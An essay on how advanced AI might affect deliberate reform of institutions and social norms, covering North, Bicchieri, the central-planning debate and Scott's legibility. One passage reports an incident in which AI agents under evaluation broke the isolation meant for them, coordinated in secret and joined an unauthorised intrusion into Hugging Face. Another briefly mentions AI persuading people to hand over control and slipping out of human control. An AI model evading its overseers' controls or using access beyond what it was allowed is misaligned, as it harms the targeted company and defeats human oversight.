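# How Far Advanced AI Could Reshape Institutions and Social Norms

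## What deliberate social change requires

Deliberate social change is the attempt to alter a society's laws, organisations or customs to reach a chosen result. Governments attempt it when they write a constitution, privatise an industry or campaign against drink-driving. Churches, revolutionary parties and reform movements have attempted it too. Many attempts miss their goal or have effects that nobody wanted. Some fail because the reformers knew too little or drew the wrong conclusions from what they knew, and better thinking could remove those obstacles. Others fail because of conflict, habit or the way people react to a reform that affects them, and it is much less clear that better thinking would help there. The distinction matters because advanced AI (AI that can do at least all the cognitive work people can do) might remove many obstacles of the first kind and leave the rest.

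A *director* is the person, group or government that sets the goal of a deliberate change and tries to steer it. Examples include a finance ministry, a dictator and a campaign against child marriage. AI might advise a director, carry out a director's orders or, on some accounts of the future, take over the role.

### Institutions and social norms

*Economic Performance through Time*, the Nobel Prize lecture by the economic historian Douglass North (1993), defines institutions as the constraints that people devise to structure their dealings with one another. They include formal rules, such as laws and constitutions, informal constraints, such as conventions and codes of conduct, and some means of enforcement. On a town road, for example, the formal rule is the posted speed limit. The informal constraint is how far above the limit local drivers consider acceptable, and enforcement is the chance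 that a camera or a police officer catches a speeding driver, who is then fined. A council can change the sign in an afternoon, but how fast people drive also depends on what local drivers accept and how the limit is policed.

North argued that formal rules can change overnight, while the informal norms that give them legitimacy usually change only gradually. Legitimacy here means that people subject to an authority accept its right to rule. Revolutions therefore change less than their supporters want, and countries that copy the formal rules of a successful market economy get different results from the original. North aimed this last point at the reformers of eastern Europe and the Third World in the early 1990s. His evidence was comparative history, and he acknowledged that no precise theory of how economies change over time existed. He therefore gave no rate at which norms change, and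 his lecture leaves open whether someone directing the change with much better tools could speed it up.

The informal part needs its own definition because people use the word "norm" for several different things. In "The Rules We Live By," the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines social norms in terms of expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow the rule (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others might punish or reward them. In her example of dividing a cake, the person with the knife would like a bigger slice but cuts equal ones because others do so and expect the same of them. Brushing one's teeth in the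 morning is just as widespread, but it is not a social norm because people would keep doing it if everyone else stopped.

Bicchieri illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In her version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player who cares only about the payoff defects whatever the other does, because defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Someone who follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and last cooperating with a defector. That person does best by matching the other player's choice. Two such people can therefore settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending on what each expects of the other.

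A reformer who wants to move a population from one pattern to the other therefore has to change expectations, and a new law that doesn't change them may not change behaviour. Bicchieri describes a society where many people personally condemn bribery, the law forbids it, and bribes are still common. A reformer could predict little about what people will do in a public office by asking about their principles, and more, though perhaps not everything, by asking about their expectations. Bicchieri offers her definition as a reconstruction that yields testable predictions, and she holds that much obedience to norms is automatic.

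### Changing a society and steering it

Some of the largest social changes happened without anyone planning them. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) credits eighteenth-century advances in printing with an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, which no printer planned. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in Henry Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (Programmable Mutter), argue that powerful technologies, from the car to social media, typically have unpredictable effects on society. These effects emerge from the interaction between a technology and its users, they argue, and can't be deduced from the technology alone. Norms may well serve a goal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, that goal is usually not why they arose.

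Even a correct forecast that AI will have vast social effects gives almost no evidence about whether anyone could use AI to get the society they want. Comparing a society before and after is enough to show that it changed, but showing that somebody steered the change also requires a record of what they said they were aiming for beforehand. Anyone trying to steer a society is also acting on one that is already changing. North describes economic change as the sum of choices that individuals and organisations make every day, most of them routine.

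*Reliable change* is a stricter form of steering, in which the intended result follows with high probability and the side effects stay within limits set in advance. Suppose the council lowers its speed limit to save lives. The change is reliable if the council could say beforehand that deaths would very probably fall by at least a fifth and that ambulances would take no more than a minute longer, and if towns that adopt the same measure on the same terms nearly always get that result. Success in one town does not establish reliability, since poor methods sometimes succeed too. The probability required depends on how much harm failure would do, so it is higher for a new constitution than for a new road sign. A director can also reliably bring about something terrible, so reliability does not make a change good.

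### Intelligence, knowledge and control

Anyone directing social change needs intelligence, knowledge of the particular society, and control over people and resources. Discussions of very capable AI tend to treat intelligence as if it included the other two. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Hendrik Luuk (2026) defines the three separately. He is writing about the risk of catastrophe from AI agents, but his definitions also apply to social reform. Of two systems with the same knowledge and computing budget, the more intelligent is the one whose hypotheses pass an agreed test more often. Knowledge is what a system can look up without running an experiment or acquiring new permissions. Control is the set of actions it can take, given its tools, physical access and authority.

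Luuk scores each quantity from 0 to 1 and writes competence, meaning impact on the world, as IKC + KC + C. The first term is intelligence working through knowledge and control, the second is existing know-how put to use, and the third is the raw effect of control. For an adviser with intelligence 0.5, knowledge 0.2 and control 0.1, the sum is 0.13. Perfect intelligence would raise it to 0.14, while doubling the control would raise it to 0.26. The exact values are unimportant, since the inputs are invented and Luuk presents the formula as a minimal sketch supported by plausibility arguments. The main point is that intelligence is multiplied by knowledge and control, so a shortage of either shrinks its contribution.

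The third term needs care when applied to reform, because it can bring about a great deal of change with hardly any deliberate direction. Luuk illustrates it with a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with little understanding. Reliable change depends mostly on the terms that contain knowledge.

Luuk argues that even a very intelligent system cannot simply work out what it does not know. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have arrived at the theory of relativity because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observation and the experiments that prompted it. Societies pose a further difficulty because many of the facts that matter are beliefs about other people's beliefs. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their roofs at night and hunted alone and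 in secret. Someone directing social change who saw so little helping and sharing might conclude that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity, and plan accordingly. On Turnbull's account, they had a strong one and hid to escape the obligations it would have imposed on them.

Some of the missing knowledge comes only from trying things, and trials take time. In Luuk's simulation, an agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r is worth testing, so its chance of a useful pick is β + (1 − β)r. A more intelligent agent, which has a higher β, can therefore outpace a less intelligent one by at most the ratio of their β values, however hard the problem is. Each test takes the same time whichever agent chooses it. When tests were quick, an agent with β = 1 finished in 9.4 units of time; when each test took a hundred times longer,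 it needed 902. This result nearly restates the assumption that intelligence cannot shorten a test, and Luuk says that the model is an illustration. But the assumption looks fair for social reform. For example, a change to primary schooling cannot show its effect on adult earnings until the pupils are adults.

Intelligence does not bring control with it either. North observed that formal rules serve the interests of those with the bargaining power to make them, so an excellent plan still needs their backing. His example is the long decline of Spain from the sixteenth century to the twentieth. Its rulers knew that things were going badly and commissioned endless appraisals of the problem. In North's view the obstacles lay in political bargaining and, underneath that, in what people believed. (He also calls many of the proposed remedies bizarre, so better advice might have done some good.)

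Two of the objections Luuk discusses bear on reform. The first, which he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from little evidence. Luuk replies that even successful reasoning has to wait for confirmation. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, for example, but did not detect it until 2012. The second objection is that a clever enough system could talk people into handing over control. Luuk replies that well-designed organisations split authority so that no single conversation can release it. That works for a payment system or a weapons key, but less well for a society, where persuading a majority of voters is a lawful way to acquire control and no second authority has to approve their decision. More intelligence can therefore help a director gain knowledge and control, but the director still has to work through other people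 and wait for events to unfold, and may fail.

Deliberate reform involves nine steps. The director has to collect knowledge scattered among millions of people, the difficulty on which the economist Friedrich Hayek rested his case against central planning. The director also has to account for how people respond to being measured and predicted, as the anthropologist James C. Scott showed they do when states sort them into categories. The third step is to predict what the reform will do and test it, which the philosopher Karl Popper thought possible only through small changes that can be undone. The director must then find aims that people can agree on, design rules that serve those aims, and win consent from people with opposed interests, or enough power to go ahead without it. Finally, officials and citizens have to carry out the change, the surrounding norms have to shift, and the new institution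 has to last without locking in its mistakes. If each step succeeded 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole reform would succeed about 39 per cent of the time. For the whole to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed almost 99 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, and a director can go back and repair one, but with so many steps, doing one or two brilliantly is not enough to make change reliable.

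### Which AI, and what kind of thing it is

What AI could add depends on how capable it is, and only the agents of late 2026 have a track record. Törnberg (2026) reports in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that they can search the scientific literature, form hypotheses, run analyses and write papers. He also describes an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate during cybersecurity evaluations, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Törnberg takes the episode as evidence that institutions emerge from interaction as well as from design. It is also a small failure of steering, because the agents built an arrangement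 that nobody had intended even though OpenAI wrote the rules of the evaluation and ran it.

Advanced AI would match people at every kind of cognitive work, from drafting statutes to handling a ministry's casework. Superintelligence would far exceed the best human minds. The mathematician I. J. Good expected the first to lead quickly to the second, because a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Claims about either level of AI rest on argument and extrapolation, as do estimates of what someone directing social change could do with it.

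Writers also disagree about what kind of thing AI is. One view is that it is a new kind of agent. For example, in the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, AI systems speed up AI research, pass human intelligence within a few years, forecast and manipulate what people do, and begin to slip out of human control. The other view, which Farrell and Gopnik developed with Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, is that large models are a *social technology* like markets and bureaucracies. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute defines a social technology as a systematic means of reorganising relationships among people.

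Social technologies work by compressing information. A price condenses what producers and buyers know about a good into one figure, which lets strangers trade without understanding each other's business. Census categories similarly condense information for officials. Farrell and colleagues see large models as doing the same for recorded culture, so that a person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Every compression leaves something out, and the omission can favour one side. The Knight essay describes the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago, where a few broad quality grades made a national market possible. The grades also let grain elevator owners mix better and worse wheat so that the blend just reached a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the wheat.

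The two outlooks differ on whether better models of the present type will become agents with goals of their own. Farrell and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that scaling would not produce such agents, and compared language models to library catalogues, though they allowed that some future system might be different. The comparison has looked strained since July 2026, when AI agents organised a break-in. The rest of their view holds up better, because what those agents achieved depended on how they had organised themselves, which is a subject that scholars of markets and bureaucracies study.

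If AI is mainly an agent, a director with the most capable system has a large advantage as long as the system keeps serving the director's aims. If AI is mainly a social technology, officials, rivals and ordinary citizens will also use it for their own ends, and the society the director is trying to steer will change before the plan is carried out.

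## Collecting knowledge scattered among millions of people

Anyone who sets out to change a society needs facts that no single office holds, such as what each firm could make, what each household would give up and which local official gets things done. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether one authority could assemble such facts. They focused on the most demanding case, an economy in which the state owns the factories and decides what each produces. Most reforms need much less knowledge, but the debate over central planning still provides the most careful account of why that knowledge is hard to get. AI has reopened this debate.

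### The dispute over central planning

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began the dispute with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He accepted that socialist planners could learn something about what people wanted by letting them swap their rations. If people trade one cigar for five cigarettes, the planners know roughly how to value each. But the state would own every machine, mine and field, so nobody would buy or sell these things and they would have no prices. Mises asked how the planners would choose between harnessing a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. The two projects use different materials and different kinds of labour over many years, and without a common unit nobody can say which costs more.

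Market prices supply the unit and reflect the valuations of everyone who buys and sells, so a producer who cannot make a profit at those prices learns that others have a better use for the same materials. Mises admitted that prices leave some things out. Someone calculating whether a waterworks would be profitable cannot include the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except through the loss of tourists. He thought people could weigh beauty, health or honour directly. Reformers often want things nobody sells, such as trust in the police, and even in a market economy they have no prices to guide them towards those aims.

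Socialist economists answered with mathematics. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) traces the answer to Enrico Barone. He showed in 1908 that a planner who knew every production method and the supply of every resource could in principle calculate an efficient way to make a given list of goods. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange turned this into a procedure. A planning board would set prices by trial and error, lowering them when stocks piled up and raising them when stocks ran down too fast. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted in *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt), recalled that Lange seemed at the time to have won. In 1990, after communist governments had fallen across eastern Europe, Heilbroner wrote that Mises had been right.

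In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek attacked the starting point of Barone's calculation. He argued that solving the equations requires data for a whole society, which no single mind ever has, so an economist who imagines such a mind assumes the problem is already solved. For Hayek, the choice between planning and markets depended on whether it is easier to bring all the scattered knowledge to one authority or to give scattered people the few extra facts they need to fit their plans to everyone else's. AI could make both easier, so even a huge improvement in what a central office can gather would not settle that choice.

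### Dispersed, tacit and not yet discovered

Hayek's case contains three claims that writers on both sides often treat as one: knowledge is dispersed, some of it is tacit, and some of it does not exist until people trade and compete. Advanced AI would affect each claim differently.

The claim about dispersal concerns facts that are easy to state but local and short-lived. Hayek's examples include the shipper who earns a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers and the person who knows of surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply. Official statistics lose such facts because a statistician must group goods that differ in location and quality. Prices can still reflect them. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises, and its users economise without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. The claim does not rule out a machine collecting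 these facts. A central computer with a live feed from every port could find the empty hold faster than the shipper if people reported truthfully, but they often have reason not to.

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use in practice but cannot fully put into words. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi put it, "we can know more than we can tell." Howes (2020), in *F.A. Hayek on the Discovery Use and Transmission of Knowledge*, gives the example of technicians who, without consciously going through the clues, see meaning in an X-ray that looks like random shapes to others. A questionnaire can't collect that skill, but a machine may be able to learn it from examples. Polanyi held that schooling in the theory of the motor car could not replace a driver's skill. Cars now drive themselves, as the Cosmos Institute acknowledges in *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay defending markets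 against the new case for planning. So people's inability to explain a skill doesn't stop a machine from learning it, at least where the skill leaves a record and somebody can tell good performance from bad.

Hayek developed the claim about undiscovered knowledge in a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002). He argued that people find out through competition which things are goods at all, and how scarce and valuable they are, whereas economists usually begin with a given quantity of scarce goods. The Cosmos Institute illustrates this with the Walkman, the portable cassette player that Sony launched in 1979. Sony's surveys consistently found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but the company's co-founder Akio Morita went ahead anyway. On this account, the product partly created the demand, so nobody could have found it in data collected beforehand.

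A single success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Morita had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach, and a better forecaster than Sony's researchers might have drawn the same conclusion from that. But even the best forecast would have been a guess until customers could choose whether to buy the machine. AI could improve such guesses and reduce the number of failed products, but somebody would still have to put a product on sale to test the guess.

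The Cosmos Institute also retells a story by the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but did not notice what she could do with them. Kirzner argues that entrepreneurs supply alertness as well as information, and the Cosmos Institute adds that alertness is hard to program. The case against AI looks weaker here, because a very capable AI might well beat people at searching known facts for a combination that everyone has overlooked.

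In the 1968 lecture, Hayek conceded that a market produces less than would be possible if somebody gathered all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire and entered it into a computer. He thought it unfair to judge markets by that standard, because no known method could reach it, and proposed comparing them with the available alternatives. Advanced AI would be a new alternative, so by his own test economists would have to make the comparison again.

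### Planning by computer

Socialists have argued since the 1930s that better computing would make planning feasible, as Conversable Economist notes in *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible* (2023). In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed to the Soviet authorities a nationwide computer network that would allocate resources without private property or market prices. The plan worried Washington enough for the CIA to set up a special task force. Glushkov argued that the network would pay for itself several times over. The authorities balked at the budget, which the Cosmos Institute puts at more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and never built the network. In 1971 Chile's socialist government began Cybersyn, a smaller project that connected enterprises by telex, but the military coup of 1973 ended it.

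We can learn little from either project about what planners could do with powerful computers, since one never started and the other lasted about two years. The long failure of ordinary Soviet planning is stronger evidence, though those planners worked mostly without such machines. In 1967 Lange wrote that he would now simply put the simultaneous equations on an electronic computer and have the solution in less than a second, and he called the market process old-fashioned. But solving the equations faster does not supply the numbers that go into them, which was Hayek's complaint in 1945.

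Dapprich and Greenwood think that computing matters more than Hayek's followers admit. They separate the supply side, finding an efficient way to make a given list of goods, from the demand side, deciding what goes on the list. Computers plainly help on the supply side, where the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich devised techniques for Soviet planners. On the demand side, many socialist proposals, including Lange's, let consumers choose what to buy in something very like a market. Dapprich and Greenwood conclude that planning might eventually generate knowledge as markets do, but that the question remains open. The hardest problem for them is that production methods keep changing. A planner can compute the best combination of known methods, but a firm under pressure from a rival may find a new one.

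### A model of who should decide

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig build a formal model of what happens when AI makes local knowledge transferable and lets a central office process more of it. The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the head office of a café chain and the managers of two cafés. They first agree who will own the premises and the ovens. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as a manager's work learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution across all the orders in which the parties could have joined the business. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use the model to compare which pattern of ownership leads to the larger total.

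The answer depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda), which is at least 1, measures how much more a party's effort yields when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy α (alpha), which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the return on her effort that a manager could still get without headquarters. If α is 0.2, a manager who broke away with her café would keep a fifth of that return.

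A manager who owns her café can fall back on it if talks with headquarters fail, which gives her an extra reason to put in effort. Under the Shapley rule, her return when she works with only headquarters has a weight of one sixth, and her return when she works alone has a weight of one half. Central ownership multiplies the one-sixth term by λ and removes the fallback. The manager therefore has a stronger incentive under central ownership if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns everything, so this condition is sufficient but not necessary for central ownership to be better. With α at 0.2, the condition holds only if coordination raises the return on effort by more than 60 per cent.

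So far, anyone could run either café. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next suppose that each café is worthless without its manager's local knowledge, which she cannot transfer. A headquarters that owns both cafés but has only one manager on its side can then use only that manager's café, so the gain from directing the two together no longer affects the bargaining. The two patterns of ownership now differ only in the fallback, which favours the managers. So if local knowledge cannot be transferred, the total is higher when the managers own the cafés, however large λ is (Proposition 2). This is Hayek's case. If AI can extract the knowledge from sales records, transcripts and recordings of people at work, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the better pattern of ownership again depends on whether λ exceeds 1 + 3α.

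Headquarters also has to make use of what it receives. With N cafés, of which headquarters can process at most K, Proposition 3 states that central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

The left side is the gain from coordination. On the right, N/K grows as the share of cafés that headquarters can handle shrinks, and the bracketed term reflects what managers would lose by giving up their cafés. For two cafés and a headquarters that can handle both, the formula reduces to 1 + 3α. For a chain of 100 cafés, it gives the following thresholds.

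| Cafés headquarters can process | Threshold for λ when α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ when α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 25 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

To justify central ownership, coordination would have to multiply the return on effort by 12 if headquarters can process information from only ten cafés, but would only have to raise it by just over a fifth if headquarters can process information from all of them.

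The fall is that steep largely because the model assumes that a café that headquarters owns but cannot process adds nothing when its manager works with headquarters alone. If such a café still earned its ordinary, uncoordinated return, the threshold would be about 3.0 instead of 12.0 for ten cafés and would stay at 1.2 for all hundred. More processing capacity would still favour the centre, but much less. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume that λ is the same regardless of which cafés headquarters coordinates or how many, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. They do not estimate λ, α or K for any real firm, so the model indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

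### What firms have done so far

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig draw their evidence mainly from retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was to carry out the plan, not to make one. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 its software was generating replenishment orders for each store. Managers at headquarters decided what each store would stock and in what quantities.

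Retailing as a whole also became more concentrated. The four largest firms' share of the American market rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Single-shop businesses' share of retail sales and employment fell from about half in 1977 to about a third in 2007. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite research showing that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow larger, mostly by increasing sales rather than staff.

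The two company histories fit the model well. The figures on concentration fit it less closely, because a few large firms could dominate a market and still leave many decisions to their local managers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from ordinary information technology. The one case in which an AI ran a business is Project Vend, where the AI company Anthropic let a language model make the main decisions for a small online shop in 2025. The shop made no profit, and some of the model's choices were absurd. Later models may do much better, but the most direct test is whether firms that adopt AI then move decisions to the centre, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still list that as future work.

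Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss three forces that could keep decisions local. First, some information may be hard to codify, especially about rare cases with little data or people with unusual tastes. Second, even if AI made every decision, signals would take time to travel, so a machine on the spot could react sooner than a distant one, and it might need the authority to deal with unforeseen events on its own. Third, people may insist, by law or by preference, that a human judge passes sentence or a human doctor signs off a treatment. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the limits on codification to shrink as AI improves, and on balance they predict much more centralisation.

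In his comment *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that knowledge will flow mainly towards the centre. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has its own tacit knowledge, about marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions are already written down in the franchise manual. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals working with AI matched teams working without it on an innovation task. He also notes that generative AI has spread quickly, with about 40 per cent of American adults under 65 using it by late 2024.

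Brynjolfsson and Hitzig had allowed for this possibility. They reply, in effect, that the centre keeps its advantage where α is low and λ is high, even if knowledge can travel both ways. The disagreement therefore depends on how much businesses gain from a single owner's coordination and how many people have access to the best AI. Platforms such as Shopify, Goldfarb's example, make the gain from single ownership harder to judge, because they coordinate payments and logistics for many small sellers who still make their own business decisions.

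### From a firm to a state

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present their work as a reappraisal of Hayek and mean it to apply to whole economies as well as firms. They list the economist Daron Acemoglu's article "Would AI–Enabled Centralized Control Work?" as related work. Goldfarb has reservations about drawing conclusions about socialism from their model, and leaves that judgment to others. There are good reasons to share his doubts.

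A firm plans inside a market. Walmart can work out whether a new warehouse is worth building because other people buy and sell land, lorries and steel. The parties in the model can likewise all measure the value of the total they divide. A state that had abolished the market in lorries and steel would first have to find another way to measure value, which is the problem Mises raised. Hayek made a similar point in 1945 when he observed that even a large, highly mechanised factory keeps running only because it can buy roof tiles, stationery and a thousand other things at short notice from people outside its own plan.

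A firm also has rivals. If the computer at Mrs. Fields had ordered the wrong cookies, customers could have gone elsewhere, and the company would have noticed. When a national planner makes a mistake, every region may make it at once, with nobody nearby doing things differently enough to reveal it. Firms have a simpler aim, too. Hayek distinguished an organisation that serves a single ranking of goals from a market order, in which people pursue many conflicting goals. A café chain can treat profit as its goal, but citizens do not agree on any comparable goal for a whole society.

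In *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023), the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela argue that advances in computation, including AI, cannot replace the market's competitive process, through which people discover what is worth making and how. As Dapprich and Greenwood summarise it, their position rests on a distinction between information, which people can write down independently of the market, and knowledge, which they generate by taking part in it. A planner who collected all the information would still lack the knowledge. This is a strong reply to Lange, but it is less effective against Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's smaller claim that firms will move more decisions to headquarters, because those firms would still compete with one another.

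The Cosmos Institute makes a broader criticism that also covers tacit knowledge. Its main example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a customer's request for more time to repay a loan. An engineer could train a model on recordings of such meetings, but somebody has to choose what to record, perhaps the transcript and the accounts but not the handshake. That choice already requires the judgement the model is supposed to learn. The way the manager asks questions also affects the conversation, and she suffers if she decides wrongly.

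The Cosmos Institute's argument is weaker than it suggests, at least for lending. Banks find out which borrowers repay, so they can test a model against an experienced manager. If the model does better, it doesn't matter much that the manager perceives the customer differently. The argument is stronger where nobody records such outcomes. A reformer who wants to know whether a village trusts its council may have no outcome to check the answer against, and much of what a director of social change needs to know is similarly hard to check.

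The Cosmos Institute also complains that defenders of planning answer every objection by imagining a system that overcomes it. That is a fair complaint against anyone who claims that planning would work today, but imagining such a system is useful for asking what would still limit a very capable AI. Even an AI with every recorded fact and every skill it could learn by observation would lack the facts that people create through their choices, including what they will want once they have seen something new. A planner could try to generate those facts by running thousands of trials with real customers. But this would mean rebuilding much of a market, because customers would need a real choice about what to buy and other people would need the freedom to try ideas that the planner thought were bad.

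### More centralised without being fully planned

None of this rules out a society far more centralised than today's. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute's essay argued that total planning may be impossible, but that states could still do perhaps ten times as much planning as they do now, and could do serious damage in the process. They would have sensor networks, machine vision and language models to observe the population and keep records on it, and they could leave most markets in place to supply prices. Such a government might assign hospital beds, run the electricity grid and direct freight from one office, while still buying goods such as roof tiles on the market.

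The comparison with firms is most convincing for services like these, which have a fairly narrow aim, buy most of what they need at market prices, and generate plenty of records. λ may also be high, because an empty bed in one hospital is useful to a patient in another only if somebody connects the two. A capable AI would then have little trouble gathering the dispersed facts Hayek described, and it would be able to gather some of the tacit ones too.

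Reform is harder than running a service because it changes the conditions under which people gathered the knowledge. Hayek observed that economic problems arise only as a result of change, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly allow that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. A ministry with excellent AI might therefore run a school system very well from the centre but find its information out of date as soon as it changed how schools admit pupils, because parents would move house and teachers would change jobs.

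Centralisation can also reduce the supply of new local knowledge. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a manager who gives up her café puts less effort into learning about the neighbourhood unless the gain from coordination is large enough to offset the loss of her fallback. If the gain is too small, a headquarters that has copied its managers' knowledge may still do well for years, but tastes change, and the managers have less reason to find out how. AI could take over some of that learning if it dealt with customers directly, though it would still be learning locally, much as the managers did.

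Hayek thought the same difficulty arises with language and most of what people inherit from their culture. Social norms are a particularly hard case because nobody trades them, so no price sums up what people expect of one another. A government that wanted to know whether officials would stop taking bribes if they believed their colleagues had stopped could survey them or have an AI read every message they had sent. It might learn a lot about what the officials expect now, but they may not know themselves what they would do until some of them stop.

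## How people respond to being measured and predicted

A government can learn a great deal about a society, but what it learns may stop being true once officials act on it, because many people change their behavior when they notice what is being counted, taxed and predicted. Unlike a rain forecast, which has no effect on the weather, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead its depositors to try to withdraw their money.

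### Making a society legible

The anthropologist James C. Scott used *legibility* to mean how far a society has been simplified into categories that an administration can record and act on. His Cato Unbound essay, *The Trouble with the View from Above*, gives a harmless example. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, while people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Both names work for local people, but several nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher would not know where to send help. The state's name for the road, Route 77, avoids this confusion.

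States often go further and change what they are recording to fit the record. Scott's main illustration, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony feared a shortage of wood and a fall in revenue from it. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They tagged every tree, and he used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians then calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters used tables of these figures to estimate the yield of a whole forest. The tables left out whatever earned the crown nothing, such as the fodder, fruit and medicinal bark that peasants took from the forest.

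Foresters then made the forest resemble the tables. They cleared the underbrush, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. An unskilled crew could now manage the forest by following a few rules. The first crop of Norway spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, was so profitable that foresters in France, Britain and the United States adopted the method. Peasants lost their grazing and firewood at once, but the damage to the timber became obvious only after foresters had planted the second crop. By clearing away dead wood and litter, they had driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that help to build soil. The first crop had relied on soil left by the old forest. Scott quotes an estimate that two or three generations of pure spruce reduced production by 20 to 30 per cent.

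Unlike people, trees don't react to being counted, so the forest example illustrates only part of the problem. The foresters' figures were good for eighty years, and what went wrong was something they had not thought to measure.

President Julius Nyerere of Tanzania wanted scattered rural families to live in *ujamaa* villages, where they would farm together and the state could provide services more efficiently. The policy began as voluntary, according to Good Authority's *What can you learn from a book about a historical policy*, which discusses Leander Schneider's history of it. When few people moved, Nyerere blamed the peasants for being stubborn and ignorant. African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020) recounts that the ruling party introduced compulsory relocation in 1972 and aimed to have the whole rural population in villages by the end of 1976. Scott puts the number of people moved at five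 million or more, and other estimates run to 80 or 90 per cent of rural Tanzanians. Homes and whole villages were burned to the ground during the campaign, and many new settlements lacked proper planning or sanitation. Scott stresses that officials favoured sites along main roads, which suited administrators better than farmers, who had to leave soils they knew.

Schneider lists disrupted farming, lost houses and land, and a contribution to a food crisis among the results. The government changed where people lived, but they went on pursuing their own interests there. Gerlach, in *Tanzania*, reports that those who had owned more land before still owned more afterwards, despite redistribution, and that old elites took control of the village administrations and obstructed collective farming. Yields stagnated, while many small commercial businesses sprang up, contrary to the programme's collectivist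 aims.

Scott argues that simplification leads to disaster when four conditions combine. The state must be able to order nature and society into administrative categories. Its leaders must hold what he calls a high-modernist faith that experts can redesign social life scientifically. They must also be willing and able to use force, and civil society must be too weak to resist them. AI would make it easier to order society into categories and might strengthen leaders' faith in scientific redesign. Whether it also strengthened rulers against everyone else would depend on who had it.

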